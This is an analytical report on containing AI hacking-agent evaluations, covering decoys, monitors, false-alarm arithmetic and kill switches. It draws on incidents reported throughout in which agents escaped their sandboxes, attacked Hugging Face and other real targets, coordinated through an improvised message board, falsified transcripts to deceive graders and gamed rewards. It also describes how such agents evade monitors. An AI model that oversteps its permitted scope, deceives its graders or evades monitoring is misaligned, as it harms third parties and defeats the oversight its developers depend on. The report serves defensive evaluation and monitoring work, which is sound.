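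Decoys exposed the attacker in 23 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs with this defence. False entry points accounted for 15 of those runs and decoy pages for 8, while fake credentials accounted for none. In the other 28 runs, the router confirmed the attacker from a recognisable attack on a part of the application that the plan had marked as risky. Roh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their system with one that simply blocked clients on the same signals. They also sent a harmless crawler through the application after each defended run. The router never mistook it for an attacker in 117 runs, but the crawler only followed links and did not log in, search or upload anything.

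Agents can often recognise decoys if someone tells them what to look for. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) gave two groups of agents the same tools, models and networks, but one group's prompt also explained the known signs of common honeypots. Both groups collected nearly the same evidence, yet the group with the explanation correctly identified 97% of the honeypots, compared with 19% for the other. It mistook a real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time. *Honeyval* (2026) tested decoy websites run by language models and found that the sites largely fooled hacking agents, which fits the *Rouxii* result for agents without the explanation.

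This advantage may not last. Tracebit expects its research to end up in models' training data soon, and then a model may know the signs without a prompt. Careless maintenance also helps the agent. A key unused for six months, or one whose name does not match those around it, stands out to a program that can compare thousands of records.

An agent that recognises one decoy can still report another as genuine. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of its 110 valid runs against the defended applications, and in five of those reports it also labelled something else a decoy. Opus 4.8 did not submit a planted secret in any of its 80 runs. Both attackers had instructions to be wary of convenient shortcuts.

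Researchers have also put honeypots on the open internet to find AI attackers. Early versions, from late 2024, contained hidden instructions that a language model might reveal itself by following. Newer models resist such instructions better, so Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, instead made agents write something, such as a change request, before they could obtain a fake credential. They could tell which of 15 models was attacking about 90% of the time, using the model name the agent gave or, failing that, its writing style. Evaluators normally know which model they are running, but such a trap could help an outside victim, who does not, work out whose test had gone wrong.

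### How many decoys are enough?

Suppose an intruder has a 20% chance of touching any given decoy, independently of the others. It misses one decoy with probability 0.8 and all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so ten decoys catch about 89% of intruders.

Independence is a generous assumption. Ghifiardi's first agent went straight to the real key and would have missed a hundred decoys placed beside its path as easily as one. Suppose that half of all agents go straight to their goal and touch nothing, while the other half explore and have a 40% chance of touching each decoy. The average chance per decoy is still 20%, but the totals are very different:

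| Number of decoys | Intruders caught if touches are independent | Intruders caught if half never explore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |

An agent that recognises one decoy may avoid the others too, particularly if they came from the same product and share the same signs. If 30% of agents avoid all the decoys this way, ten decoys catch 62% of intruders, and adding more of the same kind cannot raise that above 70%. Using different kinds of decoy helps more, as does putting one where every agent has to pass.

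A decoy that is unlikely to catch any particular agent can still be likely to catch at least one agent in a large group. If each of the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had independently had a 1% chance of touching a decoy, the chance that at least one would touch it would have been 99.9%. But the agents shared a message board, so the first to recognise the decoy could have warned the rest. The decoy might therefore have had to work on one of the first agents to see it.

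More decoys also bring more false alarms. If harmless activity touches each decoy in 1 run in 1,000, ten decoys will produce a false alarm in about 1% of runs, or roughly 100 in an evaluation of 10,000. If each alarm stops a run automatically, the tester will want fewer decoys in better places.

### Placing decoys in a hacking test

In a hacking test, decoy credentials can reveal a containment failure only if they are placed outside the scope, meaning the targets, actions and networks permitted for the run. The agent is supposed to steal credentials inside the target network, so a decoy there would trigger an alert whenever the agent did its job well, whether or not containment had failed. A company can put decoys almost anywhere on its own network, because nobody should be stealing credentials there.

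| Where the decoy is | What a touch would mean |
|---|---|
| In the target network | The agent is doing its task |
| On the machine that hosts the sandbox | The agent has probably broken out |
| In the private part of a shared service | The agent has gone beyond its permitted use of the service |
| In the tester's central store of secrets | The agent, or a service it controls, has reached internal systems |
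| On the internet, at an address mentioned only inside the test | The run has a route out |

*Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026) lists 11 stages of that attack and, for each, a Tracebit product that might have detected it. Cox acknowledges that this is a vendor's view, and decoys are easy to place well when the attacker's route is already known. Still, the list is useful because the first six stages took place in OpenAI's systems, where OpenAI could have planted decoys itself.

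A decoy's value would have depended on when agents reached it. One placed among the 956 secrets that agents read from OpenAI's central store on 19 July would almost certainly have triggered an alert, but the theft from Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. The takeover of the sandbox's host on 9 July was a better opportunity because it came two days before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's machines. A fake key that only an administrator of the host could read might have exposed the takeover. It might also have failed, because the agent that tried to reach the internet from the host found a way through the package service and may not have needed another credential. A decoy on the package service, such as a fake administrator token, would have been closer to the route the agents took.

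When a connection is open by mistake, as in Irregular's tests, an agent can use it without breaking anything, so decoys on the host would not raise an alert. A tester could instead register the web addresses used in its fictional scenarios and put a recording server at each. If an agent then looked up the fictional company on the real internet, it would reach the tester's server, which could raise an alert and end the run. In the Claude Opus 4.7 case, a tester who tried to register the fictional company's address would have found that it was already registered.

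Decoys on the internet work less well when a test permits internet access, because a visit alone doesn't show that the agent broke a rule. In AISI's tests, the tester would have needed a decoy that only a prohibited action could set off, such as a fake login for an account the agent had no permission to use. Strangers and automated scanners can also set off a public decoy. Giving each run a unique address or key largely solves this problem, because a stranger is unlikely to have it, and also shows which run set off the decoy.

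The decoys also need protection from the agent. Each decoy machine adds software that an agent can attack, and it needs a connection to send its alerts. In Ghifiardi's laboratory, the program that collected alerts had a flaw that could have let it pass requests to other internal machines, and the network settings did not reliably block its outgoing traffic. OpenAI's agents found the same kind of indirect route in the package service. Decoys that need no new software, such as an unused key in an existing store of secrets, avoid most of this risk.

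OpenAI says it is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems, among other new ways to detect intrusions. Its technical report does not describe the tripwires, specify where they will go, or give any results for them. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, which Cox quotes, OpenAI recommended honeytokens for a different purpose, to slow down agents that cannot tell whether a credential is real. Slowing an agent down helps a company under attack, but it is a drawback for an evaluator who wants to know how well the agent can hack.

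### Do decoys make a test look artificial?

An agent that suspects a trap may behave differently, so its score would partly measure its caution. People who suspect a trap also behave differently, even when there is none. Ferguson-Walter's team of three once heard that a network contained decoys when it contained none. The team spent a lot of time looking for decoys and was very confident that some real machines were decoys. In the larger trial, 53% of participants tried to use stolen credentials when there were no decoys and nobody had mentioned deception, compared with 25% when decoys were present and participants had been warned.

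Agents seem to react in a similar way. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that warning agents about possible deception made them significantly less likely to reach the most damaging outcomes. In a more extreme example from the October study, one trap was a fake security report that labelled real targets as decoys. For four of the models, runs that reached an objective fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40 with that trap alone, and some agents stopped early without touching targets they could have exploited. A tester who saw only the score would have concluded that these models could barely hack. Text traps therefore don't belong in a test of ability, at least where an agent within scope might read them.

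Silent decoys outside the scope should distort results much less, because an agent that stays within bounds never sees them and the tester need not mention them in the prompt. The trial by Roh and colleagues provides some evidence on decoys that the attacker does see. ARTEX's attacks worked on either the real application or its copy in 14 of 40 tasks with decoys and 20 of 40 without. On the new tasks, they worked in 12 of 20 with decoys and 15 of 20 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the first is partly explained by fewer valid runs with decoys, but the trial was too small to rule out a real loss of performance.

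A decoy could also do harm if an agent outside the containment boundary recognises it. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated while it was attacking real systems, and an obviously fake server on the real internet would give an agent another reason to believe this. A decoy outside the boundary should therefore end the run as soon as the agent accesses it, before the agent can draw conclusions from it.

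Testers can measure the distortion by running the same tasks with and without decoys. If decoys lowered a model's success rate from 50% to 40%, a tester would need about 390 independent runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is few for a developer that has already done more than 141,000 hacking runs.

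## How quickly does monitoring notice a failure?

Decoys can't detect an agent that leaves a test without touching one, so testers also need monitors that read what agents do and people who understand the monitors' reports. In the 2026 cases, an agent's first outside action went unrecognised for between under an hour and about seven months.

| Case | First outside action | First available signal | Recognition | Who noticed |
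|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package service, before the rebuild | 26 May | About 26 May: an internal team observed forbidden internet access | 5 July, in part | Responders, after an outage |
| Attack on Hugging Face, from OpenAI's side | 8 July | 9 July: a network control refused a connection | 20 July | OpenAI, after an alert on 19 July |
| The same attack, from Hugging Face's side | 11 July | During the attack: alerts from several security tools | By 13 July | Hugging Face |
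| AISI's cyber range | 25 July | 25 July: the transcript; first alert on 28 July | 28 July | AISI's security team |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | During each run: the transcript | 24 July | Anthropic, searching old transcripts |
| The malicious package in one of those incidents | Publication on PyPI | Publication on PyPI | Under an hour later | PyPI's automated security systems |
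| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | During the run: the transcript | August | Anthropic, collecting transcripts for METR |

### OpenAI's four signals

OpenAI had evidence of a problem almost from the start. Agents first reached the internet through the package service on 26 May. OpenAI says that around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access it should not have had.

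On 27 June, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find services that respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The responders had a nearly full diagnosis two weeks before the breach at Hugging Face, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

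The third signal came on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had made the service fail. Responders found an unauthorised administrator account, and this time they treated the matter as a security incident. But the leaders responsible for detection and response did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. Hacking tests resumed two days later.

The alert that exposed the agents arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It flagged unusual requests to an identity system from accounts belonging to the package service. By then, agents had been back on the internet for eleven and a half days, and nearly eight days had passed since they first executed a command on Hugging Face's machines. The agents had triggered the alert while attacking OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face's. OpenAI linked them to the Hugging Face attack the next day, when it found Hugging Face credentials among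 the agents' stored files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

A faster monitor would not have helped on 27 June, because the alert had already reached people who could act on it and who understood most of what it meant. They lacked a rule that agents in separate runs should never communicate, whatever the reason. OpenAI is now writing alert escalation criteria that cover this case.

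### How the other organisations found out

Hugging Face recognised the attack a week before OpenAI did, although OpenAI had the agents' full transcripts and Hugging Face had only its own security records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system in which a language model sorts security alerts to find the serious ones. The combination of several signals revealed the intrusion.

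That account is a little flattering. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's later technical report, several tools raised signals during the attack, but the system did not rate them as severe enough or connect them in time. Agents first read data from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July and took their last action at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut their access, so detection took at most about 58 hours. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East likewise reports that they spent two and a half days inside the network. Hugging Face has since arranged for a severe alert to page someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

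AISI noticed the failure partly by luck. The agent's use of Tor set off the institute's general security monitoring three days after the unsanctioned activity began. If the agent had kept to ordinary web traffic, its connections would have looked much like the tool downloads that AISI had permitted, and the alert might have come later or not at all. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and is now adding some.

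Anthropic had no alert. It began searching its transcripts on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident two days earlier. Until then, it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the runs ended. Sampling is likely to miss rare events. If a tester reviews a random tenth of its transcripts, an incident confined to one run has a 10% chance of appearing in the sample, and one that occurs in four runs, as the Claude Opus 4.7 incident did, has a 34% chance.

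The quickest detection came from PyPI, which knew nothing about the test. Its routine malware checks automatically removed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package in less than an hour. Anthropic learned of the incident only when it searched its transcripts.

### What each kind of monitor reads

| Monitor | What it reads | Example of a useful signal | What can hide an escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Destinations, volume and timing of traffic | Tor traffic at AISI | Traffic through an approved machine or a popular website |
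| Host | Programs, files and privileges on a machine | An agent taking control of its virtual machine | An agent that controls the machine and can alter the monitor |
| Action | The agent's commands and their results | Commands aimed at a company outside the scope | False records, or an attack that resembles the task |
| Reasoning | The model's written reasoning | A plan to publish malicious software | A mistaken account, or a plan the model never writes down |

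A network monitor doesn't need to interpret an agent's intentions, so an agent cannot avoid an alert by explaining itself. But the monitor can miss traffic that looks ordinary. OpenAI's agents used public datasets, text-sharing sites and similar services to control the machines they had taken over at Hugging Face, and noze points out that an alarm for disreputable web addresses would miss all of these. The agents also encoded what they sent, so a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after working out the encoding.

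Counting traffic can reveal a failure even when nobody can read the messages. Greenblatt reports that by 20 July, the part of the package service that held the main message board contained about 20 million files and folders. OpenAI had started that server afresh two weeks earlier. An alert for an abnormal number of new folders per hour would probably have gone off without anyone decoding the messages. OpenAI is adding alerts based on volume, along with others for intrusion and data theft.

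Host monitors would have been the natural way to catch the takeover of the virtual machines on 9 July. OpenAI is installing more to look for programs that gain privileges they should not have. These monitors should send their records straight to another machine, because an agent with full control of a host may be able to switch off the sensor or edit its logs. Records of who logs in and what each account requests come from outside the host, and an alert of this kind worked on 19 July.

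Action monitors reveal more about the agent's purpose, but they depend on an accurate record of what it did. During the Hugging Face attack, agents found ways to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another. Greenblatt found falsified records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the investigators reviewed. All the cases found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the program that graded their tasks, not human reviewers. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records. A tester can reduce the risk of relying on a falsified transcript by keeping a second record of commands outside the sandbox and comparing it with the transcript.

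A reasoning monitor can give the earliest warning, because a model often writes down its plan before it acts. Before Mythos 5 published its package, it wrote that doing so on the real internet would be a real-world attack and "NOT okay". OpenAI's agents also wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the grader. They worked hard to falsify their actions but made little effort to falsify their reasoning, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read it.

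A monitor built on a commercial language model can also fail because the provider's safeguards block the material it needs to analyse. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with such models, the safeguards blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. A tester should check in advance that its monitor will process this kind of material.

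### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

A blocking monitor checks each action before it executes. An offline monitor reads the transcript after the run, so it can consider the outcome. Other monitors work during the run but only send an alert, so the agent continues while somebody decides what to do.

OpenAI's expanded reasoning monitor mainly sends alerts, which the company aims to get to staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. That could have been fast enough to prevent a lot of damage in the attack on Hugging Face, since eleven and a half hours passed between the first theft of data from a Hugging Face machine and the first command executed on one.

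The Claude Opus 4.7 incident moved faster. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked its intended target for about 1,800 actions before it found the real company, and it began downloading users' email addresses 25 actions later. The whole run took about 2,070 actions, and the runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so at an even pace 25 actions would have taken between 7 and 25 minutes. At that pace, a notice after 30 minutes would have come after the downloads had begun.

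Blocking avoids this delay but relies on less information. For those first 1,800 actions, Opus 4.7 was doing what the test asked. It then did much the same thing to somebody else's website, and a monitor without a list of permitted targets would have had little basis to distinguish the two. Anthropic now asks evaluators to give the monitor the scope of the exercise and to have it cover the model's reasoning, actions and network activity together.

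### Replaying the incidents

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught its first three incidents, by running the old transcripts through them.

| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Research model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitor, which blocks the action and ends the run | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Cyber classifiers from released models | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
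| Auto-mode classifier, which denies single actions | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 7% | Denied 55% |
| Offline monitor | Missed; flagged about 1% of actions | Caught, after the model wrote about the harm | Caught; flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |

The new live monitor has the best result, though Anthropic says only that it catches these behaviours "reliably" and gives no figures.

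The cyber classifiers' perfect score is weak evidence that they can detect a failure, because they would have stopped a well-behaved run just as quickly. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the prompt described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic applied them only to the models' actions, they still flagged more than 40% of turns, including many before the model had reached the internet.

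Auto mode in Anthropic's coding product lets the agent work without asking permission for each step. Its classifier would have seriously interfered with two of the three attacks. In a small number of trials, Anthropic let the models continue after a denial. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action, which the classifier often blocked too. The research model rarely persisted after a denial, but it received very few. Anthropic suspects that the research model's attack looked too much like a normal exercise, since auto mode has instructions not to block legitimate capture-the-flag work. A monitor for hacking tests needs a similar exemption and could miss similar attacks.

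A monitor's response to a flag can matter as much as how often it flags. If auto mode denies 7% of harmful actions, independently of one another, then ten harmful actions will all go through about half the time. A monitor with the same 7% rate that ended the run at its first flag would stop 97% of attacks within 50 actions. Real flags tend to cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but ending the run makes much better use of a weak detector than denying single actions.

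The offline monitor accepted Mythos 5's repeated claim that its surroundings were simulated, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. With the research model, the written reasoning helped. The monitor flagged nothing in the actions or results, and caught the incident only because the model wrote about the harm.

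Without the reasoning, the monitor would therefore have caught one incident it missed, but missed another it caught. A tester could run two copies of the monitor, one with the reasoning and one without, and respond if either flags a problem. That would have caught all three incidents, but with more false alarms.

Greenblatt's team independently found a similar problem. When they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse transcripts, it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript. This is probably a general weakness of using language models to judge each other rather than a fault in one company's prompt.

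Based on its own replay, OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have caught "the initial relevant activity" and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. A day would have been enough to prevent the breach. But agents had reached the internet three days before the breach, so the page might still have come after the containment failure. OpenAI also reports that in preliminary tests, auto-review, a feature of its coding product in which a second model checks risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

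### Why known incidents flatter a monitor

Anthropic built its live monitor in August, after finding the three incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight made it better at finding this kind of behaviour in old transcripts. Both companies knew what to look for, and a monitor that detects last summer's escapes may still miss one that involves a different service or justification.

Three incidents are also too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. Even if a monitor catches all three, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 37% (at 95% confidence), because a monitor with that rate would catch all three about one time in twenty. These incidents are a biased sample, since somebody eventually found them, and they probably left clearer traces than any failures that remain undiscovered.

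In a simple replay, the model carries on as if nothing had happened when the monitor blocks it, whereas Mythos 5 changed its approach when auto mode blocked it. An agent that knew about the monitor might also write its reasoning differently. Finally, a replay contains no harmless runs, so a program that flagged everything would score perfectly, and the cyber classifiers come close to flagging everything.

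A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's builders have not studied. Anthropic's fourth incident, which it discovered in August, was a natural candidate, but its replays covered only the first three. Testers can also mix ordinary runs with escapes that one team stages without telling the monitor's maintainers what form the escapes will take. Anthropic calls such adversarial testing crucial for monitors that read reasoning. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work.

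### The arithmetic of false alarms

Containment failures are so rare that even a very accurate monitor will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of real failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs, including six real failures. On average, the monitor would catch about 5.9 of those failures (0.99 × 6) and flag 141 harmless runs (0.001 × 141,000). Only about 6 of its 147 alerts, or 4%, would be real failures.

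| Harmless runs wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 141 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 14 | 30% |

The detection rate hardly affects the share of alerts that are real. If a monitor caught only 90% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 3.7% of its alerts would still be real. Reducing the false-alarm rate tenfold raises the share to 30%.

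Monitoring may be quite workable even if only 4% of alerts are real. If each of the 147 alerts took an hour to investigate, one person could check them all in about four weeks, which is little work for finding six intrusions into other people's systems. The greater danger is that after twenty false alarms in a row, the person on call will expect the next one to be false too. A tester can guard against this by having each alert automatically pause the run until somebody has shown that the alert is harmless.

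The 0.1% false-alarm rate in this example is per run, but a monitor that checks every action can raise a false alarm at each one. At a rate of 0.1% per action, it would flag 86% of harmless runs of 2,000 actions. To keep the rate at 0.1% per run, it could wrongly flag only about one action in two million. Few monitors are likely to be that precise, so ending a run at the first flag is practical only for signals that almost never occur in legitimate work, such as a connection to an address outside the scope. For vaguer signals, a tester could require several flags close together before ending the run.

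A second check can also remove most of the false alarms. Suppose another monitor reviews the 147 alerts, keeps 95% of the real ones and dismisses 98% of the others. About six real alerts and three false ones would remain. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. If both treat the model's reasoning as true, the second will dismiss the real alerts.

### Searching hundreds of millions of transcripts

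Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%). Claude then reviewed all the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as severe.

People could not have done the second stage, because reading 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would take one person about 380 working years. Closer reading costs far more, even with AI. Greenblatt's team used roughly $400,000 worth of model access to study about 1,300 very long transcripts and the message board.

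The search found all four known incidents again, which is mildly reassuring, but it has the same weakness as a replay because Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like. The first review had missed the fourth incident because it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that had internet access. A monitor cannot flag a transcript it is never given, so before trusting a clean result, a tester should compare the number of transcripts searched with the number of runs that took place.

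The transcripts that OpenAI gave Greenblatt's team had only approximate start and end times, so the team had to reconstruct when each action happened. Many transcripts also lacked small parts of the record, often because a container had reset. To measure how long detection took, a tester needs a clock outside the sandbox that timestamps every action.

### How training can hide the evidence

A reasoning monitor is useful only while models write down what they are doing, and training can change that. Anthropic tries hard not to train on a model's written reasoning because it worries that this would teach the model to hide its actual reasoning. But it found that several misconfigurations had led it to train on this reasoning by accident in a fraction of its runs. In April, it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month to fix these and other faults. When it later added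 a live monitor to those environments, it modified the monitor so that training would not reward the model for evading it.

Evaluators should be careful how they use a monitor's flags. Ending a run because of something the model wrote in its reasoning does not change the model, provided that nobody uses the result in training. But if a developer trains the next model on flagged transcripts as examples of what not to write, that model may behave the same way and write less about it. An outside tester usually cannot check how a developer trained a model, so it should take a reasoning monitor's alarms seriously but not treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that a run stayed within bounds.

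## Can a run be stopped after it has spread?

Ending an agent's process stops the agent, but anything it started elsewhere may keep running. During the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent installed a small control program on the company's machines. OpenAI reports that every five seconds the program fetched new commands from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, carried them out and posted the results there. If OpenAI had ended that agent's run, the program would have kept checking for commands, and any other agent that could write to the dataset could have supplied them.

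Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes other work that can outlive an agent, such as a job scheduled for later or a task handed to another agent. Stopping the agent could also activate a program designed to act when it no longer receives a regular signal. Lu would have testers disable such a program before stopping the agent, but in an emergency they may not know it exists. Pausing the whole virtual machine from outside is safer because it freezes both the agent and any such program on that machine. A program on another machine would still act, so the stop has to cover every machine the run could have reached.

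### What a kill switch has to reach

A kill switch stops runs and withdraws their credentials and network access. The 2026 incidents show most of what it has to cover.

| What has to stop | Example from 2026 | What the tester has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Running agents | About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face | End every related run, including those that raised no alert |
| Copies of the task | ExploitGym could still start new runs | Block new launches and cancel queued jobs |
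| Copies of the model | Another version of OpenAI's research model was still running on 29 July | Lock the model's weights |
| Credentials | Agents stole a key that could create new administrator logins | Cancel the logins and replace the key |
| Network paths | Agents opened public entry points into OpenAI's systems | Close them from outside the sandbox |
| Accounts and files inside | Agents created 22 administrator accounts | Copy them as evidence, then remove them |
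| Material on outside services | One agent created 145 GitHub repositories | Ask the service's owner to remove it |

In Lu's design, the test environment logs each task that an agent starts or delegates, along with the permissions it uses. When a run has to stop, a shutdown controller uses these records to cancel the tasks and withdraw the permissions. A separate verifier then checks for anything still running. If the records are incomplete, the tester has to stop more than necessary, including unrelated work.

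Even good records of delegation would have missed the links between OpenAI's agents. Most of the agents were working on separate tasks, had no prior connection, and had found each other through the package service. This seems to be the usual pattern. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviewed 22 incidents, and in all seven that involved several agents, the agents used an improvised channel that the environment was not supposed to provide. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that when a coordinating agent shuts down, it signal its sub-agents to do the same, but that signal would not reach agents connected in this way.

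Time limits work better here because they stop an agent even if nobody knows it exists. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests them for agents that have lost their coordinator, together with caps on how many agents can run at once. But a time limit stops only the agent it applies to. Greenblatt found that a large fraction of the agents in two of OpenAI's batches stopped early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Activity fell, but other agents were still running, and they downloaded Hugging Face's source code the next day.

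Withdrawing credentials has a similar complication. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), cancelling an agent's authority should also invalidate every credential derived from it, including those it has passed to sub-agents. This works if the tester controls the source of the credentials. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents stole the key that the package service used to sign its login tokens, so they could make new administrator logins as fast as anyone cancelled the old ones.

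### How AISI and OpenAI stopped their runs

AISI's staff began reading the agent's transcript within minutes of the alert on 28 July. They found the malicious code submission to a real project and declared a security incident. Within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models. They did all this before they knew how many runs had gone wrong. Finding that out took days and involved reviewing 212,840 messages from the 122 runs, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, which summarises the institute's technical report.

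OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders took the failed package service offline, kept its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version online about five and a half hours after opening a security incident. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

The next stop began with the alert on 19 July, and most of the damage to OpenAI's own systems that day came after it.

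| Time (UTC) | Time since the alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | – | A security tool flags unusual requests |
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets |
| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Agents take control of a host machine |
| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 00:55, 20 July | 12 h 52 min | Responders delete that administrator account |

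In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used as message boards. They also blocked ExploitGym from starting, cut off outbound network access for every workload on the affected platform, and began rebuilding the compromised cluster. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down. Six days later, somebody found another version of the model still running with little traffic. A report that everything has stopped is therefore worth checking against an independent list of what is running. Lu gives this job to the verifier.

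AISI's response was clearly better, but it had an easier decision to make. A malicious submission to a stranger's project is obviously out of bounds, whereas network scanning during a hacking test can look like part of the test. AISI also had only 122 runs to stop, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The hour AISI took to shut them down came after three days of unsanctioned activity, so a faster shutdown would have made little difference to the total time spent outside containment.

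OpenAI might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by stopping the run on 27 June. It did stop its hacking tests a week later, but the attack still followed. The mistake in July was the decision to restart the tests.

### What earlier runs leave behind

On 5 July, responders treated the problem as a compromised server. They fixed the flaws they had found, and rebuilding the server wiped the message board only as a side effect. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes security specialist Jake Williams, who calls it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI did not add monitoring once it knew agents were targeting the service. The response leaders did not know about the message board, but that only partly excuses them, because they knew agents had taken control of the server and could have monitored its replacement more closely.

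Wiping the board also left the model unchanged. OpenAI had trained its research model during the weeks when the board and the route to the internet existed, and it thinks that training probably made the agents more likely to think of an unofficial message board. If so, the earlier runs had affected the model's weights in a way that cleaning up a server could not undo. Anthropic dealt with a comparable problem in February by discarding three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started gaming its rewards, so Anthropic went back to a version saved before it learned to do so.

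Leftover files caused a more direct failure on 19 July. Earlier agents had stolen the signing key and left it in the package service, and agents running on a different model used it to make themselves administrators. Deleting rogue accounts would not have kept the agents out for long while the key still worked.

In one AISI run, Mythos 5 left 33 software releases and four organisations on GitHub, as well as the 145 repositories, and exposed an access token in a public note. Chaos Labs reports that agents in separate runs found the token, took control of the same account and turned a repository into a message board. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also reused the token, registered with outside network services through the account and opened a server on its test machine to the internet. Ending the first run would not have prevented the later activity, because the token would still have worked.

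Before resuming after a containment failure, a tester should therefore replace every key that a compromised system held and erase or inspect any storage the next run can read. Accounts on outside services need the same attention. Lu wants the configuration checked and any saved material reviewed before testing restarts, and IANS advises investigating before restoring access. After the July attack, OpenAI did not automatically clear even its lower-risk hacking tests to resume, and it now approves workloads one at a time.

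### Stopping first or asking first

The two companies have different rules for responding to a monitor's alarm. Anthropic's live classifier blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a person. Anthropic asks outside testers to do much the same when a monitor detects a scope violation.

For the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI's system pages staff at any hour. They may end the experiment, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page, and says its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

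This is a real improvement on June, when responders needed a reason to stop the run. Under the new rule they need a reason to let it continue. Had it applied to the alert on 19 July, staff would have had to pause the runs by about 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. (That alert came from a security tool, while OpenAI describes the rule in connection with its reasoning monitors, so it is not certain that it would have applied.)

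This half hour could grow to an hour before anyone starts the shutdown if notifying staff takes the full 30 minutes that OpenAI targets. At the average pace of the Claude Opus 4.7 run described earlier, an agent would take between 60 and 210 more actions in that time.

The case for waiting is that most alerts are false. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *H* the harm avoided by stopping at once instead of waiting for a person, and *C* the cost of stopping a harmless run. Stopping at once is cheaper on average when

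*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

In the earlier example, a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of runs, and 4% of its alerts are real. At that rate, stopping a run immediately is worthwhile if the harm avoided is more than 24 times the cost of a false stop. If a false stop wastes $2,000 of computing and staff time, the threshold is $48,000. An intrusion into a real company could easily cost more than that once investigators and lawyers are involved. The 141 false stops in the example would cost $282,000 in total, or about $2 for each of the 141,000 runs.

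Pausing a run costs less than ending it. If the tester can save the run's state and resume it later, a false alarm might cost $100 of someone's attention, and the threshold falls to $2,400. For most hacking tests, the best arrangement is probably to pause the run automatically and have a person decide whether to resume it, so that the agent does nothing in the meantime. Some runs can't be resumed, for example because a connection to the target times out during the pause, and testers have to decide how to score them.

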